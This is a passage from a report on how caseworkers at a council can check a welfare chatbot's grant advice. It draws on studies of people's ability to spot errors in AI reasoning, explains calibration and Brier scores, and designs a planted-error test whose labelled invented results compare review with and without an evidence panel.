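The grant refusal contains an omission, and people are worse at noticing omissions than other errors. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture, a short description of a situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the situation was morally acceptable. They left some reasoning traces intact and planted one kind of error in each of the others.

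| Reasoning trace | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or fact | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

People reported errors in 15.5% of the sound traces, so the 39.4% rate for traces with omissions overstates how often people noticed the gap. Confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. It had little effect on how much people said they trusted the model, so a survey about trust would have missed the drop in error reporting.

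Moral questions are harder to check than savings limits, and each participant saw only one trace. The council should still test omissions separately, because a caseworker who catches every misread bank balance may miss rules that the chatbot leaves out.

### How calibration works

Some chatbots also state how confident they are. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If only 72 of 100 answers marked "90% sure" are right, the model is overconfident by 18 percentage points on those answers.

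Expected calibration error averages these gaps across levels of confidence, giving more weight to levels with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers at that level × gap at that level)

Suppose another 100 answers are marked "60% sure" and 55 are right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 5 = 11.5 points.

The Brier score measures the error for each answer before averaging:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

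The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. The 100 answers marked 90% have a score of

(72 × 0.1² + 28 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.234

If the model had given every answer 72% confidence, the score would have improved to about 0.202 and the calibration gap would have disappeared. But the caseworker would still not have known which 28 answers were wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

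Calibration describes groups of answers. A single refusal is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether "90% sure" was the correct level of confidence. The number also gives no information about why this refusal might be wrong.

### How well models state their confidence

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Some questions had answers that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

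A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, almost as well as the best models. Only one person took the test, so this score is a weak benchmark for people in general. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, but they may not be better calibrated. Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, did worse than the company's older ones.

Models can be far more overconfident on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time.

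The model's confidence was still useful for choosing which problems to try. It solved 4 of the 17 problems (23.5%) that it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, compared with 5 of the other 70 (7.1%). A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, so they may not resemble its confidence in finished answers.

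The council should therefore use its own past cases to check how often the chatbot is right when it gives a particular confidence level. If 72 of 100 past refusals marked "90% sure" were right, the screen could show 72% instead of the chatbot's 90%. With only 100 cases, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 62% to 80%. The council would also have to repeat the check after changing the model.

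A confidence score can influence people even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues chose claims on which the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, but people used 62.6% of its high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of its low-certainty ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which verbal hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the exact phrasing.

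### A planted-error test

The council can combine these methods in a test of its own:

1. Welfare specialists choose 200 past cases and agree on the correct outcome of each. They give 40 cases wrong advice with one known error, including some missing rules, and give the other 160 correct advice.
2. The council randomly assigns caseworkers to review the cases with or without an evidence panel. Everyone gets the full rulebook and the amount of time they would normally have.
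3. Caseworkers accept or overturn the advice and mark where they think any error is. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that similarly asked participants to comment on the step where they found an error.
4. The council counts the wrong advice that caseworkers missed, the right advice they overturned, and the time they took. A third group should decide without the chatbot, because the advice itself may make people less accurate.

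All the cases must be copies, so that no applicant receives a planted wrong decision. Suppose the test has these invented results:

| Invented result | Accept all advice | Review without the panel | Review with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice caught, out of 40 | 0 | 12 | 22 |
| Right advice overturned, out of 160 | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| Errors left | 40 | 28 + 8 = 36 | 18 + 24 = 42 |

With the panel, caseworkers catch nearly twice as many errors, but they also overturn three times as much correct advice, so more errors remain than if they had accepted all the advice. Reporting only the errors caught would hide this. The overall difference between 36 and 42 is small enough to be due to chance. To test this properly, the council would need more cases, and enough caseworkers that one unusually suspicious person could not decide the result.

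The result also depends on how common wrong advice is. The test makes 20% of the advice wrong so that there are enough errors to count. If only 10 of 200 real cases had wrong advice and caseworkers behaved as they did in the test, they would leave about 17 errors without the panel and 33 with it. Accepting all the advice would leave 10. At these rates, the panel would reduce total errors only if the chatbot was wrong in more than about 29% of cases.

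Some errors matter more than others. If all 200 pieces of advice are refusals, missing an error means denying a grant to someone who qualifies, and overturning a correct refusal means paying someone who does not. The panel prevents 10 wrongful refusals and causes 16 wrongful payments, so it would be worth using if the council considered a wrongful refusal more than 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

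A second reviewer could change the result. If caseworkers sent doubtful cases to a welfare specialist instead of overturning them, they would refer 22 + 24 = 46 cases with the panel and 20 without it. If the specialist always decided correctly, 18 errors would remain with the panel and 28 without it. The panel would then be helpful, provided the council could afford 26 more specialist reviews.

### What to show, and when

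The experiments suggest that the council should show caseworkers the evidence before the chatbot's advice. The caseworker could first see the bank statement and the rules on disregarded savings, then enter the applicant's countable savings before the screen shows the chatbot's figure. If the caseworker entered 5,700 and the chatbot had used 6,200, the caseworker could trace the difference directly to the 500 back-payment.

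Withholding the chatbot's answer makes sense when caseworkers can do the task themselves and a mistake would be serious. If they cannot do it, their first judgement may be little more than a guess. The council should not hide only the refusals, because caseworkers would soon learn what a hidden answer meant. It could hide the answer for every hardship grant, or for a random sample if time is short.

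The screen should not show everything that might be relevant. Si and colleagues found that people were no more accurate overall with passages and an explanation than with passages alone, and Warren and colleagues found that written explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. For the grant, the council could first show the caseworker the documents, a list of counted and disregarded deposits, and any missing rulebook pages. It could then show the chatbot's explanation, in plain steps and neutral wording, after the caseworker has made a judgement.

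This design would be slower and probably less popular. In the fact-checking experiment, reading the passages took 1.52 minutes longer per claim than reading an explanation. At that rate, 100 cases would take about two and a half hours longer. If the council doesn't provide that time, caseworkers may enter the first number they see to reach the advice.

### Time pressure and expertise

These studies provide little direct evidence about time pressure. Warren and colleagues gave everyone five minutes per claim and had no untimed group. They introduced the limit because early participants with unlimited time focused on the documents and often ignored the AI. Si and colleagues found almost no relationship between the time people took and their accuracy, so more time doesn't automatically improve decisions. Zhang and colleagues treat effort, mental load, expertise and fatigue as separate influences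 on how reliably people check claims. The council should run its test at the pace of an ordinary working day and include cases from the end of a shift.

Fok and Weld point out that people can verify an answer only if they know what a correct one looks like. But knowledge can also lead people to reject good advice. When participants in the fact-checking experiment wrongly rejected a correct explanation, the most common reason was that they had relied on their own knowledge or a guess. Another participant accepted a false claim about Alcatraz's music room after remembering a tour of the prison. An experienced caseworker might similarly apply a savings limit that the council has since changed.

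Most participants in these experiments were online workers, and Lim and colleagues recruited theirs through university classes. The results may therefore be a poor guide to how professionals perform on familiar cases. The council should report its results separately for new and experienced caseworkers, because a panel that helps one group could make the other less accurate.
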